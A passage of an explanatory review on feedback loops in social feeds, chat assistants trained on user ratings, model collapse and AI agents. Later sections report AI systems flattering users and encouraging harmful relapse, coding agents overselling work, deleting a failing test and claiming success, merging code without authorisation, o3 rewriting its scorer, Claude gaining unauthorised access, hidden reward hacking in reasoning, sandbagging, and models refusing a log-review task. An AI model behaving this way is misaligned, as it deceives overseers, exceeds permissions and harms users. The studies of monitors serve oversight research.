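| Whether the reader wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on. Judged by engagement, the algorithm would be a clear improvement, but users barely preferred its selection overall and liked its political posts less.

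Ratings are not a neutral standard either, which also matters for chatbots trained on them. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by what each person said they wanted, the selection became less angry. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to reorder, so a platform with many more might get a different result.

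Milli and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the baseline. People often follow accounts because the algorithm recommended them, so its past recommendations also affect the list of latest posts. If those recommendations had already led to angrier posts in that list, the comparison would understate the algorithm's total effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found evidence of this kind of lasting influence. In the summer of 2023, after Twitter had become X, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithm already and others had not, so the experiment measured the effect of switching it on and, in different people, of switching it off:

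| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (SD) | Algorithm switched off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |

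Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. A small sample doesn't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since that part of the experiment had 3,759 participants and the other part had 1,206. If switching it off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the last figure in the table would have been −0.12, which the data rule out.

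This is probably because people kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, which also changed what their chronological feeds would show. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout, a relative increase of 60%. These figures come from the small minority of participants who let the researchers record their feeds.

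Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment doesn't quite show that switching the algorithm off fails to undo its effects. People who had chosen the chronological feed may simply be easier for the algorithm to influence. Gauthier and colleagues found that differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not explain the asymmetry, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

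Still, the result is a serious problem for before-and-after audits. Suppose a regulator makes a platform switch off its algorithm for seven weeks and surveys users at the start and the end. Finding no change in their attitudes would not show that the algorithm has no political effect, because it could have changed their attitudes years ago and they could still be following the accounts it recommended. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be why an earlier experiment, which replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 American election, found no effect on political attitudes.

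Switching a feed off measures what it currently adds for people it has already influenced, but measuring its full effect requires a comparison with people who have not yet used it. For existing users, a platform could at least record which accounts they followed because of a recommendation. An auditor could then remove those accounts from the chronological feed before using it as a baseline.

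## Chat assistants trained on user ratings and on their own answers

Unlike a feed, which selects posts other people wrote, a chat assistant writes its own answers, so training can change every word that users rate. Developers start with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers, written by people or by earlier models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

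Either stage can create a feedback loop. If the reward signals include users' ratings, training favours whatever pleases users, whether or not it helps them. If the example answers come from earlier models, later models can pick up the same tendencies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its assistant ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

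The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

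Changes to the reward that are harmless separately can together favor flattery. In an invented example, the main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while each of three new signals gives the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If developers add one new signal with a weight of 10%, the frank answer still scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.63. If they add all three at 10% each, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.68.

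Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one and compares their responses. Users seemed to like the new model. They were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

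Some of the OpenAI staff who tested the model by talking to it warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI required before deployment measured it. The company had to choose between good test results and a few subjective impressions. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

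Unlike most of the reviews described so far, an A/B test measures a counterfactual, because it shows how similar users respond to the old model over the same period. The weakness here was the choice of outcomes, since OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them even if its advice gets worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

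OpenAI first tried to limit the damage by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

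OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The company doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings and how much from the other changes.

### Heart reactions at Meta

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user ratings better, because its models differed only in how much weight the ratings had. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a program to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave this new reward no weight when training one model, a moderate weight for a second, and three times that weight for a third.

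The researchers then assigned real users at random to the three models, with at least a million prompts for each. The moderate model received 9.7% more hearts than the model that ignored them, and the third model received 28% more. But only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 1.3 hearts per thousand messages instead of one, and the ratings provide no direct information about the rest.

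Answers became more "positive and bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, models could also start repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use the heart to end a conversation warmly, so an affectionate goodbye is an easy way to get one. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, though only slightly at the moderate weight, and safety scores fell in both models. Han and colleagues state in their introduction that hearts increased while helpfulness and safety were maintained, but their results show a trade-off. It was visible only because the helpfulness and safety scores came from programs trained on paid annotators' judgements, which did not depend on hearts.

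Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it also tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns down a request. A reviewer who checked only the predictor's accuracy would have missed this problem. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor to decide which models to release, but only together with separate checks, since on its own it mainly rewards a positive tone.

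### Training on simulated thumbs

Neither company reported what happens to the minority of users who reward answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model to produce more answers like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

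They did this in four settings, each designed so that harmful answers could earn good ratings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
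| Advice on a risky action | Taking the action, which the simulation made a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model only had to learn what users already rewarded, because their tastes stayed fixed, unlike those in the simulated feeds that changed what people wanted.

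In a further experiment on therapy-style conversations, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, since it is unrealistic to assume that every user would do so. The model received a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

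A reviewer could easily miss this. If 2% of users are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 users contains none of them is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

The reviewer would need to sample 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one who was affected. Even a sample with two affected users would show appropriate advice in 98% of cases, so a monthly report that gave only the average would look excellent.

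The model can also identify gameable users when their profiles do not mention gullibility. In one variant, half of the users were gameable, and the only cue was that their favourite colour was red instead of blue. The model learned this cue even faster. An auditor who did not know about the cue might write test conversations that never trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models through two published sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. The sycophancy tests measure, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. None of these tests resembles a conversation with a vulnerable person who wants permission to relapse. Training on user ratings often had no effect on the scores,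 even when all users were gameable, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to detect. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, where they made up as much as 75% of the data in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' scores on the published tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filtering model often failed to flag as harmful.

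These results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so in real products. The experiments had no real users, and some settings were artificial, such as the one in which the booking tool always failed. The models were small by current standards, though the same pattern appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), more than three times the size of the first. The 2% result comes only from the therapy setting.

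### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The company checked it for verbal habits, and included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed a few of them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but a later model, GPT-5.4, used the words even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one of the personalities that users could choose for the assistant.

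That personality, called "Nerdy", came with a system prompt asking for playful language. It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high as in other responses. The prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had also played a role. It compared answers to the same problems that did and did not contain the creature words, and checked how each reward signal scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

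OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so its effect might have been limited to those responses. To find out, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose in nearly the same proportion. For example, if 78 in 10,000 Nerdy responses and 1 in 10,000 other responses contained the word "goblin", and both rates doubled, the new rates would be 156 and 2 in 10,000. The Nerdy personality would still account for two-thirds of all mentions, so someone who looked only at that share would conclude that the word had not spread.

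Reusing the model's answers as training data can then reinforce the habit. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and a model trained on them mentions goblins more readily. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

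OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. The behavior continued after its original source was removed, much as people who switched off X's algorithm still followed the accounts it had recommended.

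Ordinary tests had not caught the problem because the answers were not wrong. A single "little goblin" is harmless, even charming, so a grader reading one answer at a time had little reason to mark it down. The pattern showed only in word counts across many answers and several versions of the model, and nobody had thought to count the word "goblin" until users and staff noticed it.

The comparison with and without the prompt is good evidence that the habit was not confined to the Nerdy personality. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because another change in training could have raised both rates. The audit of reward signals makes the Nerdy reward the most likely source, but a full test would require training a second model without it, and OpenAI doesn't report doing so. Its figures also don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reusing the answers.

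### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the reuse of model-written text without a reward that favours particular answers. They trained each generation of a model on text written by the previous one. They use the term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of information about the original data. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output may bear little resemblance to the original data, often with much less variety.

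Chance alone is enough to start this process. Suppose a rare finding appears in a share q of all medical notes, and each generation learns from M notes written by the one before. The probability that a set of notes doesn't mention the finding at all is

(1 − q)^M.

If the finding appears in one note in 1,000 and each generation uses 1,000 notes, the chance that the first round's notes all omit it is about 37%. If they do, a model that perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data will never mention the finding again. Common findings take longer to disappear, but with a fixed number of notes and no fresh data, every kind of note except one eventually disappears.

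To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small one on its own versions of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The model fine-tuned on the real text had a perplexity of 34 on real test passages. Later generations were 20 to 28 points worse if their training included none of the original text, but only slightly worse if each round included a random 10% of it. The run with 10% of the original text also trained the first model for longer, so the original text may not account for all of the difference.

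Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that it is unrealistic to assume old data is discarded, because developers usually add new data to what they already have. In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, error on the original kind of text rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. However, an image model of human faces still got slowly worse when the data accumulated, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

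They also proved a result for a simple case, in which the models fit straight-line relationships to noisy data. If new data replace old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large. After ten generations this is about 1.55, compared with 10 for replacement, and it can never exceed about 1.64. The original data are essential to this result. If developers discard them but generate a larger synthetic dataset every time, the terms become 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. The total is about 2.9 after ten generations and grows without limit, though slowly.

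Later work has made the conditions more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse is arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from models with stable sources of their own. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even without collapse, a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

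Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of nearly all variety. They consider the most catastrophic predictions implausible because these usually assume that developers throw away all earlier data, but they regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. Average error can hide that loss, since rare cases contribute little to the average.

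Keeping the original data would probably do less to stop something like the goblins. It works by limiting the errors that build up by chance, but a reward that favours goblins pushes every generation in the same direction, and human-written text only dilutes the effect.

### Models trained on AI-written medical notes

Losing rare cases would matter a great deal in medicine, where hospitals already use language models to draft notes. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested what could happen if later models learned from those drafts. They fine-tuned a language model on real clinical notes and had it write a new set. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model only on the synthetic notes, and repeated this until they had four generations trained on synthetic text. Because each generation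 started from a fresh copy, any decline came from the data and not from prolonged training.

In one experiment, each generation learned from 5,000 radiology reports. The researchers varied the share of real reports in each round, then measured how well the fourth generation predicted its own writing and how well it predicted real reports:

| Real reports in the training data | Perplexity on the model's own writing | Perplexity on real reports |
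|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 211.5 |
| 25% | 1.06 | 8.19 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 6.81 |
| 75% | 1.21 | 6.21 |

The model trained without real reports looks almost perfect when tested on text like its own. On real reports, its perplexity is nearly 200 times as high, and about 39 times that of the first model. If a hospital drew its test notes from records the model had helped to write, the test would be closer to the middle column than to the last one. The 211.5 is an average with a standard deviation of 209, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the contrast is too large to depend on it.

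Adding real reports greatly improved the last column but didn't restore the variety of what the models wrote. With 25% real reports, the fourth generation used only 43 different words, compared with 62 for the model that had seen none and several thousand in the first generation. Choosing the training reports by quality raised this to 93. More synthetic text was no substitute for real text. When the researchers increased the number of synthetic reports to 25,000 by the fourth generation, perplexity on real reports rose to 346.6.

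Measures of variety can mislead too. In an experiment with a larger model and 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456. The new words were mostly irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent, but a reviewer might have taken the larger vocabulary as a sign of richer notes.

He and colleagues also trained models to write reports from chest X-rays. Each generation of models was given the same real images but trained on the previous generation's reports. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report says "no acute findings" despite a serious problem in the image, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The size of the decline is uncertain because some of the paper's figures conflict. In one place, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the last model reports a collapsed lung in 95%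 of all images.

Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which generation had written them. They had to change 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and 87.6% of the text from the last two generations. Even the best of these models was therefore poor, so the experiment is weak evidence of how quickly the much stronger models in current use would decline.

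Conditions in the experiments were also harsher than in a real hospital. In most experiments, the researchers discarded every human-written note after the first round, and nobody corrected the synthetic notes before the next model was trained on them. Hospitals keep their old records, and doctors are supposed to check AI drafts before signing them. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual, but they doubt that hurried doctors will notice missing findings in fluent notes. They didn't test this, since their two physicians edited carefully.

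The failure was obvious when the researchers tested the models on notes written by people. A hospital can run the same test only if it knows which notes people wrote. He and colleagues therefore recommend permanently labelling AI-generated text in patients' records and requiring a minimum share of verified human-written notes whenever developers retrain a model. Without labels, a hospital would have to rely on notes from before it introduced the software, and those notes become less representative as patients and treatments change.

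## AI agents that keep memory, act on the world and write their own records

A chat assistant's answers affect later models only if developers put them into training data. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools and often a lasting memory, and its output can affect the agent much sooner. If a coding agent changes a program on Monday and saves a note about how it did so, the changed program and the note are part of its input on Tuesday, without any retraining.

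Agents also influence which cases a person examines, because they choose when to ask for help and when to report a task as finished. And they write many of the logs and summaries that reviewers rely on, whereas a bail score affects which defendants a court has outcomes for but doesn't produce the court's records.

### Self-revision at Massachusetts General Hospital

Doctors describe the same symptom in different ways, so software that searches their notes needs good instructions. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia, a system of agents that writes these instructions itself. They used 400 notes that clinicians had labelled for three symptoms: shortness of breath, chest pain and the "brain fog" of Long COVID.

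Pythia begins with a prompt that contains little more than the symptom's name. One agent uses it to classify 200 of the notes. Other agents explain the mistakes and rewrite the prompt to avoid them, and the next round starts from the new version. The researchers ran seven rounds per symptom, with no change to the underlying language model, and scored each version on the other 200 notes. Their main measure was

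F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that finds no cases scores 0.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, first round | F1, seventh round | Best F1 with a guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
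| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

All three classifiers ended up worse than they started. Pythia has one target for finding cases and another for avoiding false alarms. In each round it works on the target it hasn't met, or on finding cases if it has met neither. To reduce false alarms, it adds exclusions to the prompt, but then it misses cases and loosens the prompt again. The share of brain-fog cases it found swung between 0% and 100%. Pythia had a rule to restore the previous prompt whenever F1 fell on the notes it was learning from, but this didn't stop the swings.

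In two of the seven rounds, Pythia found no brain fog, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Only about six of the 200 test notes recorded brain fog, so a version that flags nothing is right about the other 194, or 97%. Choosing by accuracy would favor that version over one that found all six cases but raised 36 false alarms, because the second version's accuracy would be 82%.

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that monitored the results and redirected Pythia when they stopped improving. For brain fog, this raised F1 to 0.47 on the notes Pythia was learning from but lowered it to zero on the test notes, so the guidance had mostly helped Pythia fit the peculiarities of the learning notes. The second was a selector agent that picked the version with the best F1 on the learning notes after all seven rounds had finished. It avoided the collapse, and its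 brain-fog classifier scored 0.25, compared with 0.058 for a keyword list compiled by experts.

For all three symptoms, though, the selector picked the first round. It worked by discarding every later revision, including a second-round brain-fog prompt that would have scored 0.44 on the test notes. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (Massachusetts General Hospital, 2026) recommends as a general lesson that developers let such a process run and choose the best result instead of steering it. That goes further than the data, because the two remedies tied on shortness of breath and differed by 0.08 on chest pain, and the large difference on brain fog depends on about six notes from one institution.

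The better-supported lesson is that the selector needed labels the agents could not change, which it had because clinicians had labelled all 400 notes beforehand. An agent that revises itself in daily use may have only its own past classifications to check against, and these would match its current criteria even if those were wrong.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent can store a record of what it did in a task, what resulted and whether it succeeded. It can also store a lesson drawn from that record, such as a rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) argues that a mistaken lesson can keep affecting an agent after the lesson is deleted. Suppose a shopping agent fails to find a coat after filtering by size and stores the rule "never filter by size". For the next month it scrolls through long lists instead, and sometimes succeeds. If someone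 then deletes the rule, the records from that month remain, and the agent may conclude from them that scrolling is the way to shop. The paper calls this error reproduction.

They tested several kinds of memory in three simulated settings (household tasks, online shopping and elementary science) with three language models. Each agent went through ten rounds of training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on. These are the averages after the tenth round, across all nine combinations of setting and model:

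| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a standard agent called ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with fresh lessons written for a task and then discarded | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with every kind of memory than with none, so the paper's title is too pessimistic. But adding lessons to the records made agents perform worse in seven of the nine combinations. The weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, completed 9.4% of the science tasks with no memory and 7.2% with both records and lessons, and its results with both declined in the later rounds.

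Another experiment varied only whether a model kept or discarded a lesson after using it. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded its lessons and 26.7% when it kept them, slightly fewer than with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, completed 96.0% when it discarded them and 92.7% when it kept them. Both models also did better on shopping tasks when they discarded their lessons.

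This is good evidence that keeping lessons did harm in these settings. It is weaker evidence that errors reproduce, because an agent that keeps rereading one bad rule would also do worse. Wang and colleagues found that flawed lessons were associated with earlier flawed lessons, but they describe this only as consistent with their theory. Discarding lessons doesn't fully break the loop, because the records still include actions that the lessons influenced.

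*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) isolates the effect of an agent's own errors more directly by comparing a driving agent that stored its own plans with a version whose stored plans were each replaced with the correct one. The agent that stored its own plans did worse from the start. In another test, researchers put errors into the agent's initial memory and let it add nothing new, and its performance still dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. Bad records can therefore harm performance without a feedback loop, and an agent that saves its own work can add more of them.

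An agent approved in March may behave quite differently in June, even with the same version of the language model, because its memory has grown. The review can also alter the agent, because the agent will store the test tasks and draw on them later unless the reviewer freezes its memory first, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Which work reaches a human reviewer

When an agent reports that a task is complete, its user may have no reason to look further. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, measured how often such reports are wrong in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and others from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A language model used detailed written criteria to judge each session for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is, and monitor evasion, in which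 an agent weakens the review of its work without permission.

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. Some agents merged code into the main version of a program without authorisation, and some claimed approval that a reviewing agent had not given. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and zero. The two collections differed in their users and tasks, so neither set of rates applies to coding agents in general. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

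One agent was supposed to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It failed to convert one of them, deleted it, and reported the whole set as converted. The agent had changed the evidence as well as the report. If a program has 20 tests and one fails, 95% pass. If an agent then deletes the failing test, 100% pass, and a manager who follows the pass rate sees an improvement.

Agents that ask for help create a version of the selective labels problem known from bail and lending decisions. An agent that handles code changes or customer-support tickets might pass a case to a person only when it is unsure. Human corrections then cover only the cases it was unsure about, so its confident errors go unlabeled. If developers use those corrections to improve the agent, it learns most about the cases it already found difficult.

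People may also defer to an agent because there is too much to read. In August 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an investigation of misconduct by OpenAI's agents in July. They had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, including a model that had taken part in the misconduct. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the team didn't think this model had deceived them but had no way to confirm it.

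Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's warnings that the analysis agents may have made errors nobody caught, that the agents' biases probably influenced the researchers' impressions, and that one model often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers were specialists who knew the risk and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, so a busy manager is unlikely to do better. However, this is one team's account of working under pressure, and it doesn't measure whether reviewers trust an agent more the longer they work with it.

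### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers read it for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

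Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the model was probably taking more shortcuts.

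Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with those features, 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. So even the drop in disclosure was probably much smaller than 61%, and most of the change was probably in vocabulary. This assumes that shortcuts increased as fast as their typical features, which the figures don't establish.

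In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other run. But this was one small training run, not part of any production model, and the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

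### AI reviewers of agent logs

Written reasoning can mislead a reviewer even if it is sincere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *Confidently Incorrect*, Klain (2026) reports that an AI monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which treated the environment as simulated, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results.

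These rates show that the monitor's verdict depended largely on the explanation rather than the conduct, though they don't show how many of the flags were correct. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on related research that found monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

Removing the reasoning isn't always better, because the reasoning sometimes reveals the misconduct. In one log that Hall and Thompson examined, OpenAI's o3 model had changed the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and its reasoning described the plan. Every AI reviewer they tried recognised this as reward hacking. Evaluators could run the monitor with and without the reasoning, then have a person read the cases where the verdicts differ.

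Hall and Thompson tested how well current models review such logs, using METR transcripts that people had labelled for misconduct. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of innocent logs, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's logs contain sandbagging and an AI reviewer reads 10,000 of them. It catches 80 of the 100 real cases and also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only about one flag in seven is real, and 20 cases get through. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these but add more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it's essential to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.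 The estimate comes from correcting the share of logs flagged:

estimated share = (share flagged − 5%) / (80% − 5%).

Here the reviewer flags 575 of the 10,000 logs, or 5.75%, and the formula gives the correct answer of 1%. But it works only if the detection rate stays at 80%. If the agent's logs come to contain fewer signs of misconduct, as Google's training run suggests they can, the detection rate may fall without anyone noticing:

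| | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in 10,000 logs | 100 | 100 |
| Real cases flagged | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Estimated share of logs with misconduct | 1.0% | 0.47% |

The estimate falls by more than half even though the agent's behavior has not changed. To avoid this error, an operator would have to keep measuring the detection rate on new logs for which it knows the truth from another source.

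The 80% may not carry over to real use. Researchers usually produced the sandbagging examples by telling a model to do badly and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning, and a model that sandbags unprompted could leave different traces. For reward hacking, the labels came from people who read the logs. If an agent cheated without leaving any sign in the log, those people would have labelled it as not cheating, and an AI reviewer that agreed with them would have been marked correct. A perfect score on such a test therefore means that the AI reviewer finds whatever a careful person could find in the same text.

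Reviewers can also miss incidents because they aren't given the relevant logs. Anthropic first looked for incidents among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It relied on AI agents to search, and they missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, about 2% of the total. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude didn't read transcripts that contained no recognisable sign of internet access.

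### Loops without an aim and deliberate tampering

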